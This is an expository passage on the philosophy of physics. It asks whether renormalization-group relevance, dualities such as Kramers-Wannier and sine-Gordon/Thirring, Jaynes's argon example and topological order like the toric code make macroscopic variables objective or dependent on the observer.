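A disturbance with y = −2 shrinks under coarse-graining, but it becomes four times as large each time the length scale halves. If we followed the same equations toward short distances, the "irrelevant" disturbances would come to dominate and the "relevant" ones would fade. The physics fixes y, but physicists call positive values relevant because they want to know what happens at large scales. According to this objection, the renormalization group shows only that magnetization matters to a question somebody chose, whether the choice enters through the direction of the flow or, as in RSMI, through the buffer.

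### An irrelevant interaction that keeps the Sun burning

The weak interaction turns neutrons into protons and vice versa, as in radioactive beta decay. In Enrico Fermi's theory of 1934, four particles interact at a single point with a strength G<sub>F</sub> of about 1.17 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per GeV². A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy of a proton's mass. To compare this strength with other interactions at an energy E, physicists multiply it by E², which gives a pure number. The number is about 0.1 at 100 GeV and about 10<sup>−11</sup> at 0.001 GeV, roughly the energy that a decaying neutron releases. Low energies correspond to long distances, so the number shrinks as distance grows, and the interaction, with y = −2, is irrelevant in the technical sense.

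The weak interaction is feeble, as the calculation implies. A free neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average, while particles that decay through the strong interaction can last only 10<sup>−23</sup> seconds. But the strong and electromagnetic interactions never turn a neutron into a proton, so without the weak interaction a free neutron would not decay. The Sun depends on the reverse process. Its main fusion chain starts when two protons meet and one of them becomes a neutron. This happens so rarely that a typical proton goes billions of years before it takes part. An irrelevant interaction therefore makes only a small correction to processes that the relevant ones already produce, but it can be the sole cause of a process that they don't produce.

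G<sub>F</sub> itself hardly changes between these energies, and the suppression comes from the factor E². Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, objects that physicists use a sliding energy here because dimensionless numbers are convenient. A fixed energy would also remove the units, and the suppression would disappear. Stretching the low-energy theory until it covers the same range of energies as the original also produces the suppression. That makes sense when comparing two descriptions of a magnet to find a fixed point, but Ruetsche doubts that it makes sense for someone who only wants the theory that works at low energies.

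She also thinks the standard argument explains too much. It is meant to explain why successful particle theories are renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measurements is enough to remove the infinities from their predictions. According to the argument, nonrenormalizable interactions fade as the energy decreases. Yet Fermi's theory is successful at low energies and isn't renormalizable.

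The factor E² is more than a convention, though. A neutrino's chance of interacting with matter falls as its energy falls, and one can measure this without rescaling any couplings. The sliding scale compares interactions at the energy of the process under study, but someone still has to choose that process.

### What a blurred observer can tell apart

Relevance can be defined by what an observer can detect instead of by distance, as Bény and Osborne (2015) do in *The renormalisation group via statistical inference*. In their setup, Bob tries to work out the state of a physical system from measurements that pass through a noisy channel whose properties he knows. He starts from a hypothesis and asks whether the true state differs from it slightly in some particular way. If he needs ten times as many experiments to detect the difference as an observer with perfect instruments would, its relevance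 is 1/10.

*Renormalisation as an inference problem* (Bény and Osborne, 2018) gives an example with two qubits (two-state quantum systems), only one of which Bob can see. If he hypothesizes that both are completely random, any change in the visible qubit has relevance 1, and a change in the hidden qubit or in the correlation between the two has relevance 0.

Now let Alice's system be a particle whose position follows a bell curve of width τ, and let Bob's readings have a random error of width σ. The relevance of a shift in the mean is

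$$\eta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is the share of the variance in his readings that comes from the particle itself. A change in the spread has relevance η², and a change in the skewness η³. If the error is three times as wide as the curve, these are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Suppose Bob gives up on everything beyond the spread. A particle whose energy contains a small x⁴ term then looks the same to him as one without it, provided that he adjusts τ to give the right spread. Dropping a term and changing another to compensate is also what renormalization does to a theory.

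For a field that extends through space, Bob blurs positions over a distance σ and misjudges the field's value by an amount y (here an error, not an exponent). In the classical case, a wave with wavenumber k has relevance

$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{1 + y^2\,(k^2+m^2)\,e^{\sigma^2k^2}},$$

where 1/m is the field's correlation length. With m = 1, y = 3 and σ = 1, a uniform change (k = 0) has relevance 0.1 and a wave with k = 3 about 0.0000014. Combinations of several waves fade faster, because each additional factor costs roughly another y². Correlations among a few long waves are therefore the easiest features to detect. Physicists call them n-point functions at low momentum, and quantum field theory keeps these same quantities fixed when it changes its short-distance cutoff.

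So relevance doesn't have to presuppose an interest in long distances. Bob may want to learn about the short waves, but his instruments prevent it. However, most of the preference for long waves comes from the blur that Bény and Osborne assumed. If σ is 0 and nothing else changes, the uniform change is 9 times as relevant as the wave with k = 3, instead of about 73,000 times. An instrument that recorded only the slope of the field, with the same error y and no blur, would reverse the order, giving the uniform change a relevance of 0 and the wave with k = 3 a relevance of 0.09.

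Bény and Osborne note that their framework also allows experimental limits "not necessarily related to scale". Bob must also decide how many features to keep. Their definition therefore makes relevance depend on the observer's instruments instead of the observer's interests, much as Edwin Jaynes tied thermodynamic variables to what an experimenter can control. The definition is not certain to match the usual classification everywhere. Preliminary calculations showed agreement for classical fields but suggested that quantum fields may differ in important ways.

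### How information about parameters disappears

This dependence on instruments would matter less if all ordinary forms of coarse-graining preserved the same information. In *Information loss under coarse-graining*, Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018) study this using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter and doubles when the amount of independent data doubles.

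Their simplest example is a particle that makes random hops. Someone watches it for a fixed time but records its position only after every n hops. Information about the average hop stays the same, because the average depends only on where the particle started and finished. Information about the variance falls as 1/n, since there are n times fewer readings. Information about skewness falls as 1/n², and information about kurtosis as 1/n³, so with n = 100 only a millionth of the information about kurtosis remains. The renormalization group classifies these parameters the same way, with the average as relevant, the variance as marginal and the rest as irrelevant.

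For a magnet near its critical point, Raju and colleagues argue that coarse-graining preserves information about the relevant parameters. Information about an irrelevant parameter falls as b<sup>−(d−2y)</sup>, where b is the length scale, d is the dimension of space and y is again the exponent. In two dimensions with y = −2, each doubling of the scale leaves 1/64 of that information. Relevant parameters grow in the usual picture, but the information about them doesn't, because coarse-graining can't create information.

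The formulas seem to support a slightly narrower claim, because in them information about a parameter is preserved only if its y is at least d/2. In the two-dimensional Ising model this limit is 1. The magnetic field has a y of 15/8, which is above the limit, and a temperature offset has a y of 1, which is equal to it. A parameter with a smaller positive y would be relevant, but information about it would still be lost. The argument also assumes that the flow is linear, and Raju and colleagues say their confidence in the result for magnets comes from earlier numerical work.

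The result is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the parameters, but it does depend on what the coarse-graining discards. Someone who subtracted the average hop from every record and kept the individual deviations would lose all information about the average but almost none about skewness.

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, define scale by how finely the available data can distinguish one model from another, rather than by distance. As data accumulate, statistical learning moves a model toward the true one. Berman and colleagues reverse this process by discarding data, and show that the result has the form of a renormalization flow. In particle physics, their scale corresponds to the highest energy an experiment can reach, but the definition also works where there is no physical distance.

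They illustrated the idea with a neural network that compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. They calculated the Fisher information for each of the 15,680 weights in the compressing half and removed the weights with the lowest Fisher information. The network still worked well after losing more than half of these weights, and it did better than when they removed the same number at random. Beyond a certain point, removing the numerically smallest weights worked better than using Fisher information.

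These rankings of individual weights depend on the scheme. Doubling every weight leading into one of the 20 units and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but it cuts the Fisher information of each incoming weight to a quarter, which could push that weight below the cutoff. The rankings also depend on the task. The corners of digit images are almost always black, so weights attached to those pixels hardly matter, but a network for compressing photographs would need them.

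In *Data Field Theory*, Finotello, Lahoche and colleagues (2026) take their scale from the eigenvalues of a data set's correlation matrix. They compare these eigenvalues with the pattern that pure noise would produce, and put a cutoff between signal and noise where the pattern breaks down. They call this cutoff objective, but also write that information has "no absolute definition" and that the cutoff depends on the noise model. These statements are compatible if "objective" means question-relative, so that the data determine the cutoff once someone has decided what counts as noise.

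### Laws that hold whoever is looking

The most promising reply to the objection starts from the system's behavior instead of the observer's abilities. Large-scale variables often obey their own laws. If the sugar concentration in still water varies in gentle ripples a centimeter long, the ripples fade over about 80 minutes, while millimeter ripples fade in about 50 seconds. One can predict this fading from the concentration alone, without knowing where any molecule is, and the ripples fade whether or not anyone is watching.

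Katie Robertson uses this kind of independence to justify coarse-graining in statistical mechanics. In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2020), she rejects the common justification, that our measurements are imprecise, because it makes the irreversibility of large-scale processes look like a product of human limitations. She instead justifies coarse-graining on the grounds that leaving out the right details reveals a self-contained dynamics. In *Abstraction and its Limits* (2016), Eleanor Knox argues that changing the quantities we use can provide explanations that aren't just the detailed account with parts left out, as in the thermodynamic treatment of phase transitions.

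This reply does establish a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Unlike a centimeter ripple, the total amount of sugar in a million tiny cells scattered at random through the water has no simple law of its own, because its future depends on the concentration around every cell. This is the kind of difference that had to be present for the oil and water layers to belong in a description of their jar.

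Too many variables qualify. A ripple a thousandth of a millimeter long obeys the same law as the centimeter ripple but fades in about 50 microseconds. To prefer the longer ripple is to prefer what lasts, so the interest in long distances has become an interest in long times. Informational closure also admitted too many variables, including the noise pairs and even the complete microstate.

Two well-known accounts of higher-level description permit this choice. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list. He accepts that two observers may pick out different patterns in the same data, each with its own error rate, and both be right. In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore start with whatever quantities an observer can measure and refine the description until its present state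 contains everything from its past that helps predict its future. The dynamics determine how much refinement is necessary, but the starting quantities depend on the observer, so Shalizi and Moore call macrostates both subjective and objective. On both accounts, the system determines which descriptions work, and an observer's needs or abilities help determine which of them to use.

### Creatures much larger than atoms

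One might answer that observers have little choice about their interest in long distances. An eardrum is so much larger than a molecule that it responds to pressure rather than to single impacts. Any creature of that size would presumably encounter pressure, temperature and concentration, whatever its interests. Bény and Osborne's calculation makes this argument precise by showing that limited resolution is enough to favor long wavelengths.

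It is a good explanation of why different observers would agree, but they would agree because they are similar. There are also exceptions, since large animals have evolved to detect some microscopic differences that affect their lives. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to single photons, and the two mirror-image forms of the molecule carvone smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway. All large animals also live off sunlight, which depends on an interaction that is irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense.

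Physicists sometimes refer to the observer in the same way. *Renormalisation and Realism* (Butterfield, 2026) summarizes the standard view as the claim that non-renormalizable interactions contribute negligibly "at the energies we can reach". The size of their contribution at a given energy is a fact about nature, but the claim also depends on which energies we can reach. On this reply, large-scale variables are therefore relative to a question, though one that nearly every observer of our size shares.

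### Realism about effective theories

An effective theory describes a system accurately over a limited range of scales and isn't meant to be accurate at shorter distances. Porter Williams and James Fraser argue that scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least partly true, should believe an effective theory's claims about the scales where it applies. The renormalization group supports this by showing which claims are insensitive to unknown short-distance physics. Realists have always had trouble saying which parts of current science will survive. Fraser (2018) suggests that this is more manageable one theory at a time.

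If realism about scales is right, the physics at a given scale doesn't depend on who studies it. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, discusses a remark by Jeremy Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta that the exact definition of a renormalization flow is "up to the theorist". She agrees that physicists use many different approximations, but argues that there is presumably a fact about what physics occurs at each scale, and therefore about how the scales are related.

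Adlam's argument puts the scales on a more equal footing, so it doesn't support giving long distances a special status. She points out that physicists often run the flow backward. For example, they measure the strength of the strong interaction at one energy, calculate it for higher energies, and find excellent agreement with experiment. In her view, the flow of couplings is reversible except at fixed points, even though coarse-graining loses information about individual microstates. The reversal works only while the theory keeps the same form. If an interaction has almost vanished at long distances, physicists must put it back into the equations with the right tiny value, which they may have no way to measure.

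Ruetsche questions how much the renormalization group can protect a realist. Her talk *Scale invaders and the ascent of pessimism* (2025) describes the realists' key idea as using separated scales to identify "the right variables". The usual worry about realism is that many successful past theories turned out to be wrong. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022), she argues that the renormalization group only makes this worry "retreat a level". The calculations that support universality cover only theories in the mathematical space on which the flow acts. If the true short-distance physics lies outside that space, they offer no guarantee. *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the realist against this objection, partly by citing scientific evidence about which theories the space needs to include.

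Even a complete defense of effective realism would show only that a description is true at its own scale. Fermi's theory is accurate at low energies, so an effective realist has good reason to believe in beta decay and the interaction behind it, even though that interaction is irrelevant in the RG sense. A realist therefore can't use RG relevance as the test of what is real, and growing under the flow doesn't make a long-distance variable more real than a short-distance one.

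## Dualities and rival macroscopic descriptions of one system

Choosing a scale does not always determine which variables to use. Some systems have a duality, an exact match between two descriptions with different basic variables. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found one in 1941 in the two-dimensional Ising model, where a magnet at high temperature matches one at low temperature.

### Kramers-Wannier duality

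Take a square grid of spins with coupling K, and place a "dual" spin at the center of every square. The dual spins form a second square grid with a coupling K* of its own. The two magnets match if

$$\sinh 2K\,\sinh 2K^* = 1, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad e^{-2K^*} = \tanh K.$$

A coupling of K = 0.30, well on the hot side of the transition, gives K* = 0.617, well on the cold side.

The match comes from adding up the weights of all the microstates in two ways. In the original magnet, the weight of two neighboring spins σ and σ′ is cosh K (1 + σσ′ tanh K). Multiplying these factors together gives one term for every possible set of links. Summing over the spins cancels each term in which some site touches an odd number of the chosen links, so only closed loops survive, with a factor of tanh K for each link. In the dual magnet, the boundaries between regions of up and down spins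 form closed loops on the same links, and each link multiplies the weight by e<sup>−2K*</sup>. The two sums agree term by term when tanh K = e<sup>−2K*</sup>. The total weights (the partition functions) are then equal apart from a factor that varies smoothly with temperature.

A phase transition makes the partition function singular, so a transition at K requires another at K*. If there is only one transition, K and K* must be equal there, so K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407. Kramers and Wannier found the critical temperature this way before Lars Onsager solved the model (Fradkin 2016, *Disorder Operators and their Descendants*).

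Averages match too, though not in the obvious way. Ferrari, Gupta and Iqbal (2024), in *Machine learning and optimization-based approaches to duality in statistical physics*, give the rule for two neighboring spins:

$$\langle \sigma\sigma' \rangle_K = \langle e^{-2K^*\tilde\sigma\tilde\sigma'} \rangle_{K^*}$$

Here σ̃ and σ̃′ are the dual spins on either side of the link. One can check the rule at the critical coupling, where neighbors agree 85.4 percent of the time and the left side is therefore 0.707. The right side is 0.414 when the dual spins agree and 2.414 when they differ, which also averages to 0.707. But in any one microstate the product σσ′ is +1 or −1, so it never equals the right side. The rule therefore relates averages, and cannot convert a microstate of one magnet into a microstate of the other.

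### The disorder variable

In 1971 Leo Kadanoff and Horacio Ceva expressed the dual spin in terms of the original spins. They drew a line between the centers of two squares and reversed the sign of the coupling on every link it crossed, so that the neighboring spins on those links have lower energy when they are opposite. They defined the correlation between two "disorder variables" at the ends of the line as the total weight of this altered magnet divided by that of the ordinary one. This correlation equals the correlation between two ordinary spins at the dual coupling.

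In a cold magnet nearly all the spins are aligned, so every reversed link raises the energy, and the correlation falls exponentially as the line gets longer. At K = 0.617 it drops by roughly half with each extra lattice spacing. In a hot magnet only the surroundings of the two endpoints matter, and the correlation levels off at a nonzero value. The disorder variable therefore has a nonzero average only in the hot phase, where the magnetization is zero.

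| | Original spins, K = 0.30 | Dual spins, K = 0.617 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetization | 0 | +0.98 or −0.98 |
| Correlation of very distant spins | 0 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of very distant disorder variables | 0.96 | 0 |
| Symmetry between up and down | Intact | Broken |

The two descriptions have the same critical exponents and, apart from a smooth term, the same free energy. In the quantum version of the model, a chain of spins in a transverse field, they also have the same energy levels, up to boundary effects. They differ in their order parameter, in the symmetry that is broken, and in which variables are local, because a disorder variable is a product of factors along a whole line of links. *Dualities of Fields and Strings* (Polchinski 2014) states that in the quantum chain, the operator for one dual spin flips an entire half-line of original spins.

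The course of the line is partly conventional. Flipping every spin between an old line and a new one moves the reversed links without changing the total weight, so only the endpoints matter, and Fradkin concludes that disorder operators are really local. This holds only when we consider disorder variables alone, because moving the line across a spin that we are also averaging changes that spin's sign. We can treat either the spins or the disorder variables as local, but not both at once.

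This is a problem for the criteria that seemed to pick out magnetization. At the critical point the disorder variable has the same scaling dimension as the spin, 1/8, so a rule that selects the lowest scaling dimension cannot choose between them. RSMI does choose, but only because its coarse variable H is a function of the spins inside one block. The line leaves the block, so no filter can compute a disorder variable, however flexible the network. As in the RSMI-NE runs on hot and cold magnets, the filters would be random for samples at K = 0.30 and uniform, with 1 bit of information, for samples of the dual spins at K = 0.617. (Part of the contrast comes from the edges of the grid. Duality on a finite grid can turn a periodic boundary into a fixed one, and with a fixed boundary the majority direction is known beforehand, so the bit disappears.)

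In the model with two auxiliary spins per site, the change of variables preserved mutual information because it renamed variables site by site and so left each block intact. Duality, by contrast, rearranges which variables lie in which region, so "block" and "environment" no longer mean the same thing afterwards.

I think a real magnet's surroundings give us a good reason to prefer magnetization, because the spins belong to atoms and an outside field acts on each of them directly. *Jena lectures on generalized global symmetries* (2024) states that, in the three-dimensional model, only quantities unchanged by flipping every spin correspond directly between the two descriptions, while a quantity that changes sign acquires a "tail" in the other description. A magnetic field is therefore simple to describe in terms of the original spins but awkward in terms of the dual ones.

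The choice then depends on what the magnet interacts with, which is a physical fact, not a preference. But the magnet's zero-field energy function does not contain that fact.

### Particles that are twists

Duality can also change what counts as a particle. The sine-Gordon model describes a field φ in one dimension of space that behaves like a row of hanging pendulums joined by a rubber band. A small swing can travel along the row. Turning one end through a full circle creates a twist, which can move along the row but can't disappear while both ends hang down. When the field is quantized, its small swings are particles called bosons. Its twists are called kinks.

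In 1975 Sidney Coleman matched this model to the Thirring model, whose basic particles are fermions (particles that cannot share a state, like electrons) that interact when they meet. In Polchinski's notation, the strength β of the sine-Gordon interaction and the strength g of the Thirring interaction are related by

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4\pi} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + g}.$$

A fermion in the Thirring model is a kink in the sine-Gordon model. The number of fermions in a stretch of space, with antiparticles counted as −1, is the number of full turns the sine-Gordon field makes from one end to the other. When g is large, β is small, so the bosons interact weakly while the fermions interact strongly. The known mass formula makes the boson lighter than the fermion for g above π and heavier for g between 0 and π, so neither is consistently the better candidate for the elementary particle.

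Coleman compared series expansions of the two theories term by term, which is a proof only if the series converge. Benfatto, Falco and Mastropietro (2007), in *Massless Sine-Gordon and Massive Thirring Models*, proved that the theories match when the interactions are confined to a finite region. *The Coleman correspondence at the free fermion point* (2020) proves the match at g = 0, where the fermions don't interact but the sine-Gordon field still does. It also proves that correlations in the sine-Gordon theory, the harder of the two, decay exponentially.

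### One theory or two

De Haro and Butterfield (2017), in *A Schema for Duality, Illustrated by Bosonization*, define a duality as a relation between two theories that have a common core and the same structure with respect to that core. One might infer that only the core is real. For the Ising model, the core would include energies and loops but neither kind of magnetization, so magnetization, a familiar macroscopic variable, would be an artifact of the description.

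The definition of duality doesn't imply that dual theories describe the same state of affairs. In *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018), Butterfield distinguishes duality from equivalence and argues that dual theories can make conflicting claims about the world. James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen, in *Motivating Dualities*, also object to assuming from the start that dual models represent the same state of affairs. They think a duality gives physicists a reason to look for a shared picture of reality but doesn't supply one. Polchinski considers it "fruitless" to argue over which set of fields is fundamental, since both are ways of approximating a single quantum theory.

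Polchinski's view suits a theory of the whole universe, because nothing outside the universe could favor one set of variables. But a magnet in a laboratory has a field coil around it, and the two descriptions of the magnet differ on where the atoms' spins are and which way they point.

### Machine searches for dualities

Ferrari and colleagues asked whether a neural network could find the Kramers-Wannier duality from simulations. Their program adjusts the coupling of a candidate dual magnet together with a small network that translates products of neighboring spins. The aim is to make the correlations of nearby links agree between the original magnet and the candidate. On an 8 × 8 grid, they ran the program 15 times for each original coupling, from three different starting values.

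The solutions fell on three branches: the original magnet, the same magnet with every second spin renamed, and the Kramers-Wannier dual. In the dual solutions, the network also identified the links of the dual grid. All three branches match the correlations, so the data did not favor one set of variables. The starting point and random sampling determined where a run ended.

Ferrari and colleagues gave the program a good deal of help. They chose how the translation of horizontal links relates to that of vertical ones, and the program found no duality with other choices. Training became unstable when they allowed more couplings. A second method, which assumes the dual grid and uses the flip symmetry to work out the translation, gave an approximate dual for a magnet with weak diagonal couplings. Ferrari and colleagues hope to find new dualities but have not reported one.

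Later work mostly deals with dualities whose rules physicists already know. Nathan Seiberg proposed in the 1990s that certain supersymmetric theories, which pair bosons with fermions, have the same long-distance physics even though their basic fields differ. For example, a theory with three "colors" of charge and five "flavors" of matter matches one with two colors, five flavors and some extra particles. The first has eight force fields and the second has three, so the number of basic variables also differs. Larger theories consist of many such parts, and applying the rule to one part after another can generate infinitely many dual descriptions.

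In *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities*, Heckman, Meynet and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to guide a search for the steps connecting two Seiberg-dual theories. Most of the theories had 13 parts or fewer and were up to 12 steps apart. Among the methods that always found a path, the most efficient combined the networks with a strategy that physicists use by hand. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes problems of the same type. These programs show that two descriptions are dual, but they don't single out either one as preferred.

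### Jaynes and the two kinds of argon

Rival descriptions can also both work without being equivalent. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes discusses two gases at the same temperature and pressure, separated by a partition. If the gases differ and there are equal amounts of each, removing the partition lets them mix and raises the entropy by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. The paradox is that this rise stays the same however slight the difference between the gases, but jumps to zero if they are identical.

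Jaynes argues that entropy measures how many microstates are compatible with the macro-variables an experimenter has chosen to observe or control, and is not a property of the microstate itself. He credits this explanation to Willard Gibbs's work of the 1870s. Two experimenters who choose different macro-variables can assign different entropies to the same gas in the same microstate, and both be correct.

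He illustrates this with an invented discovery. Suppose argon comes in two kinds that behave identically in every present-day experiment, but only one of them dissolves in an undiscovered element, "Whifnium". Today's chemists assign no entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, and all their predictions are correct. Later chemists build a piston of Whifnium, which only one kind of argon can pass through. As the gases mix, the trapped kind pushes the piston and does work. With a second piston that only the other kind can pass through, they obtain the full work of mixing, nRT ln 2. For one mole at 300 kelvin that is about 1,700 joules, enough to lift a ten-kilogram weight nearly 18 meters.

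Someone who didn't know about the two kinds of argon would see heat turn entirely into work while the argon apparently stayed the same, violating the second law of thermodynamics. To the later chemists, the entropy of the argon has risen by exactly as much as the entropy of the surroundings has fallen. Someone who knew that one of the two kinds was itself a mixture could fool them in the same way.

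The later chemists know everything the earlier ones knew and more, and their description predicts more experiments, so one could object that the two descriptions aren't rivals. But Jaynes points out that the later chemists may still choose not to use the pistons and go back to the old variables, which remain correct for every operation that doesn't separate the two kinds. Adding more distinctions doesn't lead to a best set of variables either, because it ends with the complete microstate, for which there is no thermodynamics left to do.

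The choice of variables is still constrained. Jaynes requires reproducible relations among them, such as the one between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. A piston that let both kinds of argon through would not work under any choice of variables. He also treats an apparent violation of the second law as a sign that the set of variables is incomplete, and says the experimenter should then look for a macro-variable that someone or something is changing unnoticed.

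## Topological order and the limits of local coarse-graining

Some phases of matter have topological order, which no measurement on a small region can reveal, however good the instrument. By contrast, a chemist with the right instrument could sort Jaynes's two kinds of argon one atom at a time. Topological order is a hard case for RSMI and other methods that summarize a system block by block.

### Ising gauge theory

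The first example came from a question about duality. In *Duality in generalized Ising models*, Wegner (2014) recalls asking whether the three-dimensional Ising model has a dual, as the two-dimensional model does. In 1971 he found that it does, but the dual is a different kind of magnet, now called the Ising gauge theory.

In the three-dimensional Ising gauge theory, spins sit on the links of a cubic grid, and the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each small square. Flipping all six spins on the links that meet at one site doesn't change the energy, because each square at that site contains exactly two of them and its product stays the same. Since this holds at every site, each spin is up as often as down at every temperature. The magnetization is therefore always zero and can't serve as an order parameter.

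The product around a square is unchanged by these flips but is no better as an order parameter. Wegner used the duality to show that correlations between such products in the cold phase correspond to correlations in a hot Ising magnet, which decay with distance. The same argument applies to every other quantity computed from a small region. The model still has a phase transition because its dual has one, and the duality formula puts it at K ≈ 0.76.

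The phases differ in how the average product of the spins along a closed loop changes as the loop grows, so no single loop size is enough to distinguish them. At K = 0.3, in the hot phase, the average for a square loop ten links on a side is about 10<sup>−53</sup>. Doubling the side gives about 10<sup>−212</sup>, because the exponent grows with the area inside the loop, a behavior called an area law. At K = 1, in the cold phase, the same doubling only lowers the average from 0.97 to 0.95, because the exponent grows with the loop's length. Wilson used the same kind of loop in his theory of quarks, where an area law means that the energy needed to separate two quarks keeps rising with distance.

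### The toric code

Alexei Kitaev's toric code, proposed in 1997, is a quantum relative of this model. It has one qubit on every link of a square grid that wraps around in both directions to form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Measuring a qubit gives +1 or −1. In a ground state (a state of lowest energy), the results around every square multiply to +1, so each square has an even number of links with the result −1. If we draw a short stroke across each of these links, the strokes join into closed loops. A second term in the energy flips the four qubits around a site, which adds a small loop or reshapes the existing ones. Each ground state is an equal superposition of all the loop patterns that such flips can turn into one another.

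These flips can't change whether the number of loops running around the torus in a given direction is odd or even. The two directions give four combinations, and therefore four ground states. To distinguish them, we multiply the results along a line that goes all the way around the torus. The product is −1 if an odd number of strands cross the line. Aguado and Vidal (2007), in *Entanglement renormalization and topological order*, note that any other line in the same direction gives the same answer. A small patch contains only pieces of loops, whose statistics are the same in all four states.

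Topological order also affects entropy. The entanglement entropy of a region measures how uncertain its state is to someone who ignores the rest of the system. In the toric code we can calculate it by counting. Suppose that loops can cross the edge of a disc-shaped region at n places. That would allow 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of crossings, but closed loops leave the region as often as they enter it, so the number of crossings is even. Half of the patterns drop out and the others are equally likely, which gives

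$$S = n\ln 2 - \ln 2.$$

If the boundary has 20 places, the entropy is 19 bits. Any 19 of the places look like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the missing bit comes from a constraint that involves all 20.

In 2006 Kitaev and John Preskill, and independently Michael Levin and Xiao-Gang Wen, proposed using this constant to identify topological order in general. A disc with perimeter ℓ has entropy S = αℓ − γ. *Entanglement bootstrap approach for gapped domain walls* (2020) describes α as non-universal, meaning it depends on microscopic details, and γ as the topological entropy. *Fusion rules from entanglement* (Shi, Kato and Kim, 2019) proves that γ = ln D, where D depends on the types of particle-like excitation that the phase allows and equals 2 for the toric code. The proof needs only two assumptions about the entropies of small discs, and uses neither the Hamiltonian nor a choice of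 effective theory.

So small discs can contain the evidence for which kind of order a system has, even though no small disc shows which ground state it is in. However, an entropy depends on the region's entire quantum state, which one would have to reconstruct from many identical copies because a single measurement isn't enough.

### Why every local summary scores zero

The first assumption of Shi and colleagues uses almost the same geometry as RSMI. A disc V is the block, a ring B around it is the buffer, and everything outside is the environment E. They assume that

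$$S_{VB} + S_V - S_B = 0.$$

The area formula satisfies this equation. The ring has an inner and an outer edge, so its entropy contains both perimeter terms and, in the toric code, the constant −γ twice. The entropies of the two discs together contain the same terms, so everything cancels, including the topological part. If the whole system is in a pure state, the left side equals the mutual information I(V:E), which is therefore zero. Since I(H:E) can't exceed I(V:E), it is also zero for every coarse-graining rule.

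Shi and colleagues point out that spins at infinite temperature have zero mutual information too. An RSMI search would therefore return random filters for the toric code, as it does for a very hot magnet, and would not reveal which of the two systems is highly ordered. They expect the assumptions to hold only approximately in real materials, with errors that shrink exponentially as the discs grow beyond the correlation length. A block would then share a little information with its surroundings, but it would come from ordinary fluctuations. The exact assumptions also exclude chiral phases, which physicists expect to have a nonzero correlation length. *An entropic characterization of Haag duality* (2026) proposes approximate versions that would cover these phases.

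Whether RSMI fails depends on the shape of the block. Suppose we take snapshots from an equal mixture of the four ground states. The block is a band that runs all the way around the torus, and the environment is a parallel band far away. The product of the spins along a line around the torus is the same in both bands, so they share exactly 1 bit. RSMI would then learn the variable that distinguishes ground states, provided that the network can multiply many spins. A filter that only adds spins would miss nearly all of the bit, much as it missed the magnetization hidden in pairs of auxiliary spins.

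The number of ground states the toric code has on a torus and the value of its topological entanglement entropy γ do not depend on an observer's choices. In that respect topological order is as much a fact about the system as magnetization is. But an observer who could examine only compact blocks, one at a time, could not tell the four ground states apart, however much data they collected. What a method finds therefore depends on which observables it can use as well as on the question it is given.

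### Entanglement renormalization

Local coarse-graining can preserve topological information if it uses a different criterion for what to discard. In ordinary blocking of a quantum system, neighboring blocks are entangled across their shared edges, so the number of states to keep per block grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Guifré Vidal's entanglement renormalization removes short-range entanglement before merging each block, using "disentanglers", which are reversible operations on qubits near the edges.

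Aguado and Vidal carried this out exactly for the toric code, with 16 qubits per block. The disentanglers separate four qubits from the rest, and the merging step separates another eight. Each of these twelve qubits ends up in a known state that is the same for every ground state, so discarding them loses no information. The remaining four qubits per block form a toric code with twice the lattice spacing, so the toric code is a fixed point of the transformation.

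Every step also preserves the products along lines around the torus. On a finite torus, one can repeat the steps until only a few qubits remain, and these hold the two bits that distinguish the four ground states. The earlier steps are the same for all four states. By contrast, the ground state of a magnet with ordinary order gradually loses all its entanglement under this procedure.

Each operation in entanglement renormalization acts only on nearby qubits, so locality alone doesn't explain why RSMI fails. Entanglement renormalization discards a qubit once it is independent of the others, whereas RSMI keeps only the information in a single block that helps predict a distant region. But Aguado and Vidal designed the operations by hand, using moves already known to preserve the topological features. Their result shows that a suitable coarse-graining exists, and leaves open whether a program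 could find it from samples.

### Haah's code

In fracton models, even entanglement renormalization doesn't lead to a fixed set of large-scale variables. Jeongwan Haah's cubic code has two qubits at each site of a three-dimensional grid, and each term in its energy involves eight qubits. As in the toric code, no local measurement distinguishes the ground states. Haah (2013), in *Bifurcation in entanglement renormalization group flow of a gapped spin model*, gives their number as 2<sup>k</sup> on a grid of L × L × L sites with opposite faces joined:

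| Sites per side, L | k in Haah's code | k in the toric code |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 | 2 |
| 17 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 4,094 | 2 |
| 1,025 | 2 | 2 |

In general, k = 4L − 2 when L is a power of two, and k = 2 when L is one more than a power of two. Increasing L from 1024 to 1025 therefore reduces the number of ground states from 2<sup>4094</sup> to four, even though renormalization normally removes details as small as one extra layer of sites.

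Haah found an exact coarse-graining for this model. Doubling the lattice spacing splits the code into a copy of itself and a copy of a second model, which act on separate qubits. Each copy of the second model splits into two copies of itself at every further doubling, so after n doublings there is one copy of the original and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 copies of the second model. The original has two qubits per site and the second model has four, so each coarse site holds 4 × 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 qubits. If L = 2<sup>n</sup>, only one site is left, and its number of qubits, 4L − 2, equals k.

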